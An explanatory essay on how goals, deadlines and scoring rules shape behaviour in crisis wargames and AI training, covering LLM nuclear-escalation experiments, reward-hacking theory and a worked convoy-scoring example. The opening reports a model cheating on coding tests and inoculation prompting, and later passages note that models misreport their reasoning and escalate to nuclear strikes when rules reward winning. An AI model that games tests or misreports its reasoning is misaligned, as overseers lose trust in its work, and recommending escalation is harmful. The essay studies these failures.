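Researchers have proposed improvements to inoculation prompting, such as mixing in honest examples or including a password in the instruction so that the developer can block it later. Anthropic has already used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the company's risk reports. Rogero notes that Opus 4.6 nevertheless tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one METR task set. Inoculation may still have worked, since it mainly aims to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, and no copy of Opus 4.6 trained without it has been published for comparison. But a model that passes by exploiting the tests learns little about programming, even with permission, so developers also have to repair the environment.

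## Crisis games played by people and by language models

In crisis games, players control states or organisations in a confrontation. Nobody knows how many points an outcome such as a ceasefire is worth, so these games have no check comparable to running a program's tests in a coding environment. The designer still has to tell players what their goals are, when play will stop and which losses count. These choices probably explain part of why language models used nuclear weapons in most games in some recent experiments.

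### Games without a natural score

In 1914 a *Scientific American* correspondent watched a game at the US Army War College and wrote that the officers played it to learn from their mistakes, not "to see who will win". War Room (2026), the college's online journal, quotes the correspondent in an article about a new teaching game.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative wargames, which have set types of move, from qualitative ones, in which players respond in their own words. When an umpire decides the outcome of each response, players have no formula to exploit, but the briefing then gives them a goal, much as a scoring rule would. A player told to win will look for whatever the umpire is likely to count as winning.

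A crisis game that ends in disaster can still be useful. The American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The result would be misleading, though, if the players launched because their instructions rewarded only victory, and not for reasons that real leaders might have.

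### The first experiments with language models

Many later studies respond to the game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played eight nations, each with its own history and objectives, for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, which the game's designers scored for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The agents' task was to pursue their nations' objectives, and the designers used the scores only to measure behaviour.

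All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was the only model that had not been trained with human feedback, a method in which developers reward the answers people prefer. These models are now several generations old.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness varied by model and by how the researchers collected the answers. Having a model write out a discussion among the players, rather than simply state the team's actions, affected both its aggressiveness and the number of actions it chose.

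### A game that gave territory to whoever escalated more

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions at the same time. Every action had a number hidden from the models: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 80 for a full conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

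At least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of the games. Payne reports this as tactical nuclear use, which may slightly overstate how often that happened, because two of the actions above 450 are threats.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring rules suggest a simpler explanation. Proposing a ceasefire had a value of −15, so a side that proposed one lost ground even to an opponent who only returned to the start line. No ending rewarded both sides for a settlement. Heavier fighting wore down both armies, which gave players some reason for restraint, but the published rules include no penalty for civilian deaths.

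The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, so they could not calculate this in advance, but they could see territory change hands after each turn. The scenarios also pushed them in the same direction. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the player backed down.

Another rule may have rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon. Threats to destroy cities had values of 850 and 950, but they counted as only 350 towards territory until one side carried out a nuclear strike. Payne wanted this rule to separate threats from use, but it also meant that a small strike made a player's later threats count for more than twice as much. It is unclear whether any model identified this effect.

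Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Payne states this clearly but still includes both cases in GPT-5.2's totals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to this. The objection is fair because the accidents were part of the adjudication, and a table of players' behaviour should leave them out.

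### What a known deadline did

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that play would stop after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The win–loss records in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
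|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

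Frank's cadets had the same incentive to spend their support units before the game ended. A player who is behind on the last turn should strike whenever that improves the chance of winning, unless the strike itself costs enough points. A last turn is therefore most dangerous when the winner takes everything and the damage is free. (A designer can also hide the last turn or choose it at random.)

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Players read in one scenario that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and in another that all options must be considered when the alternative was national destruction. GPT-5.2 may have responded to these sentences as much as to the deadline. The contest for minerals is a better test because its briefing does not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2's highest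 actions there were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the games without a deadline, but it played that scenario only twice.

Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the annihilation scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. Comparing play with and without enforcement in that scenario would keep the story fixed and come much closer to isolating the deadline's effect, but the paper's list of 21 games doesn't include the unenforced version.

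### Changing the goal or the prompt in the same crisis

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to testing the effect of the goal by itself. League and Dawson set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let AI players choose their own goals. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the two states still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

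This suggests that the goal mattered more than the weapons, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations. Like Payne's rule, their goal specified what Red should achieve without penalizing any means of achieving it.

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' game with different prompts, using a small model, Mistral-7B, and running each version ten times. The average escalation score was 6.37 with the original prompt. It fell to 4.61 when each nation first had to write how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and to 2.76 when it had to write about ways to de-escalate. Making the model's output less random, with the original prompt, lowered the score to 3.33.

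They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The experiment only weakly supports this, because they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that did nothing for 14 days would have had an excellent escalation score, much as an idle team did well in DARPA's hacking contest.

Other researchers have kept the goal fixed and varied how much a player needs to escalate to reach it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state, Alpha, on the last move of a game. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the other state, Beta, could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians. For six of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs in which each one launched.

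| Model | Alpha losing, English (%) | Tied, English (%) | Alpha far ahead, English (%) | Alpha far ahead, Japanese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

When Alpha was far ahead, choosing level 8, the highest level of conventional war, was as good for it under the rules as launching, although Touchent describes launching as always the best move. Beta could not go above level 8, and nothing changed if both sides chose the same level, so Alpha was certain to win by 55% of the disputed resource to 10%. The rules ranked destroying Beta and winning without destroying it as equally good, so even a tiny penalty for destruction would have made launching worse than level 8.

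The language of the prompt did not change the rules either, but it affected how some models behaved. In the same scenario, an instruction to write all analysis in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. A goal of winning without penalty therefore allowed a launch but did not determine whether one happened.

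### The same model without an instruction to win

GPT-5.2 was also tested in a much larger study that had no winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to recommend what a named state should do. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. They recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

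GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of Jensen and colleagues' questions. DeepSeek V3.2, also tested in both studies, showed nearly the same contrast. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the goal alone, since Touchent's enemy was defenceless and Alpha had already armed its weapons. Still, the contrast shows that a model's launch rate in one game does little to predict what it would recommend in another.

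In some versions of their scenarios, Jensen and colleagues also told the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers in which the model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Changing which state the models advised had a larger effect. The average share was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. When the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

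### Menus, training and knowing that it is a game

A menu of actions can push players towards force if it leaves out what they would rather do. League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, which could explain part of the difference between their results. To test the effect of their menu, Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an option. Models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, and reviewers judged that most matched the model's usual choice. Of the 12 alternatives that differed, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

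The menu therefore had a modest effect in that study. It can't easily explain Payne's results, because his models left eight peaceful options unused. A better menu would not have helped much while the rules penalized every concession.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. They argue that published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and contains little about accepting defeat or ending a war. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Training data drawn from these texts would include few of the private discussions in which officials express doubts.

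Training must matter, because Touchent's models played under identical rules and ranged from never launching to always launching. The difference between English and Japanese also fits the idea that models draw on different texts. But a general bias towards escalation would not by itself explain why League and Dawson's players made peace until Red got a goal. Most likely, training determines how readily a model escalates, and the goal determines whether escalation is useful. Payne similarly thinks that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of defeat led it to escalate anyway.

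Models may also behave differently in a game because no lives are at stake. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The game setting therefore changed whether these models would answer, but their refusals don't show what they would recommend in a real crisis. None of these studies seems to have compared models told that the crisis was real with models told that it was a game.

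League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate two of the explanations, using one scenario and one fixed version of a model. In half of the runs, the model would choose its moves from a menu, and in the other half it would write its own. Within each half, some players would receive a goal and others would set their own. League and Dawson estimate that the experiment would take a few hundred runs, which would cost little compared with almost any wargame for people.

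### People also escalate when nothing is at stake

League and Dawson, like Rubel, say that games give people a strong bias towards action. High escalation by language models in a game therefore isn't evidence that they are more reckless than people, unless people play the same game and escalate less. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of students at American universities with six language models in the same four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The students and models chose economic, security and political actions from fixed lists, and the researchers rated how severe each action was. Both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models' written reasons were mostly about cooperation and stability,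 even as their actions became more severe.

The increase may be partly an artefact of the wildfire simulation, which had only one round. Judging by the numbers of decisions, the first-round totals appear to include it. Leaving a natural disaster out of the second round could raise the average severity even if no player became more aggressive. The students and models also became less alike. The best-matching model made the same choice as the students in 54% of first-round decisions and 33% of second-round ones, so students and models can respond with similar average severity while making quite different decisions.

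One advantage of human players is that someone can question them afterwards. Panda and Reddie consider the discussion after the game essential because it reveals why players acted as they did. An officer can admit, for example, to launching only because the game was about to end. A model can also write an explanation, but League and Dawson warn that models sometimes misreport their reasoning. Repeating a game hundreds of times does not solve this, because every copy of a model has the same biases.

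### Tabletop exercises about AI risk

The best-known crisis game about AI itself is Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) says the game is meant to explore plausible futures for AI and make participants aware of catastrophic risks.

These purposes can conflict, as demonstration and testing did in Millennium Challenge. A game that ends in disaster after a reckless race may raise awareness effectively, but it is weaker evidence that real companies and governments would race, particularly if the players knew beforehand that the exercise was about catastrophe.

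The published insights come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. The questions included what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views. Facilitators see far more games than any player does, so their impressions are worth having. But those questions are about the future of AI, not whether the game's goals and ending encourage players to race.

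Players might race because they think real leaders would, because their team's goal rewards being first, or because play stops before anyone faces the consequences. A facilitator could test the effect of the goal by giving groups otherwise identical briefings, but telling some to lead the field and others to keep their country safe for the next twenty years. To test the effect of the early ending, some groups could play two more turns after the first team builds a very powerful system. If players raced much less in those versions, that would suggest the original rules caused much of the racing.

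## How to design and test a scoring rule

In most of these games and training environments, designers found the faults in a scoring rule after someone had exploited them. A designer can catch many faults earlier by working out on paper how a few imagined players would score, but probably not all of them. Two theoretical results, one from AI research and one from economics, help explain why.

### How rarely a score is safe to maximise

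In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the proxy reward an agent pursues with the true reward its designer cares about. They call the pair hackable if one policy can earn a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If the pair is not hackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, it never ranks a set of rooms above one that the owner prefers. If it gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out as long as their combined value is no greater than the value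 of any single thing it includes.

Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 but is worth 1. This problem is general. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

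The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick a plan at random once, at the start, and then follow it. If the proxy is unhackable, both rewards share a best plan and a worst plan, and the agent can choose between these two with any probabilities. Suppose a third plan is worth as much as a 70% chance of the best plan and a 30% chance of the worst by the true reward, but only as much as a 50% chance of each by the proxy. A 60% chance of the best plan and a 40% chance of the worst then scores higher than the third plan by the proxy but lower by the true reward. An unhackable proxy allows no such reversals, so every plan must be worth the same mixture of best and worst under both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all plans identically.

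The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on what happens at each step. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum. It can be avoided on a finite list of policies, because some proxy always exists that differs from the true reward without reversing its ranking of any two policies on the list. A designer who tries four strategies has such a list, and a score that ranks all four correctly may still rank other strategies wrongly.

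This is a strict standard, since one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no player would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and others. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than an ordinary reference policy. This definition is closer to what an exercise designer needs to know, which is whether officers who play for points do the job worse than officers who follow normal doctrine.

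### When a weak incentive is better than a strong one

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work is on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort, and doesn't mind how the owner wants that effort divided between timeliness and the unmeasured qualities. The job is worthless to the owner if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured qualities.

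Suppose the contractor will work eight hours a day for the fixed fee. The owner can ask for four hours on speed and four on detail. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor earns more from an hour on speed than from an hour on detail. All the hours then go to speed, and the job is worthless. Penalising speed doesn't help either, because the contractor then ignores the schedule and works less overall. The best bonus for speed is therefore zero.

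This conclusion depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. If doing one makes the other easier, the same model favours a larger bonus. The conclusion also depends on the contractor being willing to work without a bonus. Cadets under orders are somewhat willing to work without points, but an AI agent that learns only from reward is not, so a staff college can remove the points from a game more easily than an AI developer can remove the reward.

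Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two other remedies. An employer who can't measure a task can restrict the activities that compete with it, and can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a staff college could score gunnery in one exercise and leave campaign planning to an instructor's judgement in another. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who use a proxy must limit either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises. The minimum distances for the X-62A limited the available policies.

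### Scoring a supply convoy

In an invented exercise, a commander has to move 10 trucks and 4 escort vehicles along a road to a depot, with enemy vehicles waiting in ambush. The exercise is meant to teach officers to get supplies through and keep enough vehicles to do it again the next day.

Rule A pays 10 points for each truck delivered and 10 for each enemy vehicle destroyed, both of which seem worth rewarding. The designer tries the rule on four strategies, as DARPA's contest designers recommended. The idle commander never leaves camp. The hunter sends the escorts after the enemy and neglects the trucks. The dasher sends the trucks off at full speed and leaves the escorts in camp. The balanced commander keeps the trucks and escorts together. The table gives the designer's guesses about how each would do, assuming the enemy destroys every truck that sets out but doesn't arrive.

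| Strategy | Trucks delivered | Enemies destroyed | Escorts surviving | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunter | 2 | 12 | 2 | 140 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Dash | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Balanced | 8 | 3 | 3 | 110 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Under Rule A, the hunter wins despite losing eight trucks. The designer could try to fix this by reducing the value of a kill. At 5 points per kill, the balanced commander beats the hunter 95 to 80. But a hunter who killed sixteen enemies instead of twelve would score 100 and win again, so whether this fix works depends on how many enemies the scenario contains.

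Rule B drops the points for kills and multiplies two shares, as the hacking contest did:

score = share of trucks delivered × share of escorts surviving

The hunter's score falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, but the dash and the balanced convoy tie at 0.60 (0.6 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.75). The dash lost four trucks and their crews, which lowers its score under Rule B only because their cargo wasn't delivered. The rule gives credit for keeping escorts for the next day, but no similar credit for keeping trucks.

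Rule C therefore replaces the second share with the share of all 14 vehicles that survive. The balanced convoy keeps 11 of them and scores 0.8 × 11/14 = 0.63. The dash keeps 10 and scores 0.6 × 10/14 = 0.43.

The designer guessed these outcomes, so the next step is to vary them. If the dash delivered seven trucks, it would score 0.55 and still lose. If it delivered eight, it would score 0.69 and win, which is reasonable because it would have delivered as many trucks as the balanced convoy without losing an escort.

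### What Rule C still misses

Under Rule C, an idle commander scores 0, the same as one who loses all 14 vehicles. An officer who correctly judges the road impassable therefore gains nothing by staying in camp. If the exercise should also teach officers when not to go, the designer could weight Rule C at 80% and the share of vehicles that survive at 20%. The balanced convoy would then score 0.66, the dash 0.49, the idle commander 0.20, the hunter 0.10 and a commander who lost everything 0. Setting out would be worthwhile only if the commander expected to score more than 0.20.

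Rule C also sets an exchange rate between trucks and escorts that the designer may not have intended. A convoy that delivers all ten trucks and loses all four escorts scores 10/14 (0.71), which is higher than the balanced convoy's score. That ranking might be right if a garrison is about to run out of ammunition, but it is wrong if another convoy has to leave in the morning. If the unit always needs two escorts, the designer can fail any convoy that returns with fewer.

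The rule counts trucks rather than cargo, so if the software lets a truck dump its load to go faster, the empty truck still counts as delivered. A truck also counts the same whether it arrives at noon or at midnight.

The rule can also reward bad decisions on the last turn, because nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. Suppose eight trucks have arrived, a ninth is hiding safely a few kilometres short of the depot, and three escorts are left. If the commander waits, 12 vehicles survive and the score is 0.8 × 12/14 = 0.69. If an escort drives out to draw the enemy's fire, the enemy destroys it but the truck gets through, and the score rises to 0.9 × 11/14 = 0.71. On a real road, the truck could have waited for dark and arrived without any loss. Trucks might also race into a depot that the enemy has almost surrounded, and they would count as delivered and surviving even though the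 enemy would capture them within the hour.

### What board-game designers have learned about winning

Commercial wargame designers have worked on such problems for decades. Their advice comes from experience and playtesting, with few controlled comparisons, but their customers look hard for ways to win.

Designers disagree about when to write the victory conditions. Emrich (2019), in *Vom Sieg (On Victory)*, says a designer should start with them, as a good teacher writes the test before the lessons. Napoleon Games' *What is Victory?* puts them near the end of development, because the designer first has to see what each side can achieve. Both can be right, since the convoy's designer needs to know from the start that tomorrow's vehicles matter but can set the exact weights only after seeing how many trucks usually get through.

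Several designers make the score account for later battles. In *The Complete Wargames Handbook*, Dunnigan (1997) describes the victory conditions of a game about the American advance on Metz in September 1944. The Americans win by taking the city or getting past it. The Germans have to stop them with as few troops as possible, because they need soldiers for other battles. Weuve and colleagues warn against leaving out conditions because they seem too obvious to state. If the briefing tells players only to defeat a certain country, they may start a global war to do it and think they have won.

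Linked games can teach the same lesson without extra points. In *The Game of Design*, a collection of articles mostly by Kevin Zucker, the player Vince Hughes compares single Napoleonic battles with linked ones. To bring back a unit from a demoralised formation, a player rolls a die and loses the unit for good on a 5 or 6. Hughes says, without giving counts, that players in single battles always roll because they have nothing to lose, while players in a linked campaign often keep such units out of the fight to use them in the next battle.

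Zucker's rules for placing points are also useful. They allow points only for places that the two sides will have to fight over, and limit them to about 35 or 40 on a full-sized map so that casualties and captured baggage still matter. The score in this series combines eight factors, which makes it harder to win by exploiting one of them but gives players more combinations to exploit. *Chapter 12*, from an online book by another wargame designer, advises keeping the score simple enough for players to see at a glance whether they are winning.

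When one side has a large advantage, the designer can set each side a different target. In an example from the game designer Tom Russell, the Confederate player has to outscore the Union by 6 points for a minor victory and by 10 for a decisive one. *Chapter 12* describes a game about Sedan, where the Prussians trapped a French army in 1870. The French player can't realistically win the battle, so the game measures whether the player does better than the French commander did. An instructor could likewise compare each convoy commander with the usual result on the same road, since delivering five trucks through a heavy ambush may show more skill than delivering nine along a quiet road.

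*Chapter 12* also warns against adjusting points to compensate for a fault elsewhere in the game. If ambushes destroy trucks too easily, the designer should correct the ambushes, because a higher value for each truck would leave officers with a false idea of the danger.

### Last turns, random endings and hidden endings

Players discover the last-turn rush quickly. *my first last turn terrain grab has left me surrely*, a 2002 forum post by iron_weasel, describes a first multiplayer game where the opponent charged an objective on the final turn. Russell criticises an old game about the Battle of the Alma in which one or two British units could win by standing on a road, even with the whole Russian army around them.

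One way to fix a scoring rule is to give credit only for gains the player could keep. Russell suggests requiring a clear line from the captured road back to the British side of the map. *Chapter 12* suggests that a German player should need three divisions in supply to hold Moscow, not just one unit that happens to reach it. In the convoy exercise, a truck could count as delivered only if the depot still had an open road behind it.

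In Russell's *Shields & Swords II* series, each player checks for victory at the end of the other player's turn, so a sudden gain counts only if it survives the opponent's reply. The convoy's designer could likewise give the enemy one more turn before counting vehicles. This would discourage racing trucks into a doomed depot, but sacrificing the escort would still be worthwhile under Rule C.

Designers can also give points for every turn that a player holds a place. According to Wargame Space, *War in the East* does this for certain cities. Under such a rule, a city captured on the last turn of a twelve-turn game earns a twelfth as much as one held throughout. But the value per turn needs testing, since Cannon and Goericke's agents learned to walk past the enemy when a bonus of this kind was large.

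Designers can also make the ending uncertain. Delta Vector's blog post *Game Design #111* (2026) describes a common method. After turn 5, the players roll a die and continue on a 3 or higher. They need a 4 or higher after turn 6 and a 5 or higher after turn 7. The game therefore ends after turn 5 a third of the time, after turn 6 another third and after turn 7 two-ninths of the time. It continues past turn 7 in the remaining ninth.

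Suppose a rush gains g points if play stops and loses l points if it continues. If p is the chance that play stops, the rush is worthwhile when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

On turn 5, p is 1/3, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. By turn 7, p is 2/3 and the gain needs to be only half the loss. The rising odds thus bring back much of the incentive that the die was meant to remove. A constant chance of one in three would avoid this, but about one game in eight would still be going after turn 9. (For an AI agent, a constant chance of ending has the same effect on average reward as a discount factor.)

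Some players dislike random endings. Bell of Lost Souls' *40K* compares them to moving the goalposts. The complaint is stronger in a graded course, where two officers could make the same decisions and get different marks because of a die roll. A hidden ending is fairer because every group plays to the same last turn, which the instructor chooses beforehand and keeps secret. This works only if players can't guess the last turn from the timetable, so the instructor should schedule more time than the game needs.

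Removing the time limit would make the hunter's approach sensible again, even under Rule C. Delta Vector points out that a player with unlimited time can destroy every enemy first and then complete the mission safely.

Letting players control when a game ends also has risks. Russell's *Player-Driven Time Pressures* describes games that end when a deck of cards runs out. In the *Combat Commander* series, players who want a shorter game can fire pointless shots to use up cards.

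### An order of work and what it costs

The designer should first write down the purpose in a sentence or two, including which losses matter and what the force must do after the game ends. This takes perhaps an hour or two of meetings, but a sponsor who wants both a demonstration and a test may have to choose one.

The designer then works through the test strategies, which takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet for something like the convoy. The designer should include a strategy that saves everything for a last-turn rush, and should vary the guesses about how well each strategy does. For an AI environment, an audit by an attacking agent also takes computing time.

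Players should then try the exercise with their orders but no score. These trials show whether the game works and how people play when they have no points to chase. Dunnigan suggests half a dozen to dozens of plays for this kind of testing, depending on the game's complexity. Six three-hour trials with four players each would take 72 person-hours, which is a lot if the players are officers. An AI developer can instead compare the trained agent with a simple scripted one on measures that are not part of the reward.

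After that, the designer adds the score and watches people play for it. If they lose more escorts than before, the points are a likely cause. The designer now needs testers who play to win and exploit obvious loopholes, although Dunnigan complains about such people in early tests, when they should be checking the mechanics. A small prize for the most absurd winning plan would be worth offering. Some games should be what Dunnigan calls blind tests, with the designer out of the room, because a designer who is present tends to explain what the rules were supposed to mean. Each team also needs an observer or a log of its orders.

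Watching may also reveal behaviour that the score doesn't explain. Delta Vector describes how players of *ARC Raiders*, an online game in which players collect valuables and try to leave alive, often avoided fighting each other in the first weeks. That was the better strategy, but many soon went back to shooting each other. If convoy commanders hunt the enemy under a rule that gives nothing for kills, changing the scoring weights probably won't stop them, and the instructor will have to address the behaviour.

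After every revision, the designer has to run the test strategies again and repeat at least some of the trials. Revisions also make earlier scores hard to compare with later ones, so the designer should stop changing the rule before anyone's grade depends on it. A fault found after that can go into the instructor's notes until the next course.

A 45-minute debriefing takes up almost a fifth of a four-hour session, and a designer who leaves it until last will probably lose it when the game overruns. The instructor should ask the winners which decisions they made for the points and whether they would have sent that last escort out if they had expected another turn. The designer can use their answers to decide what to fix next.
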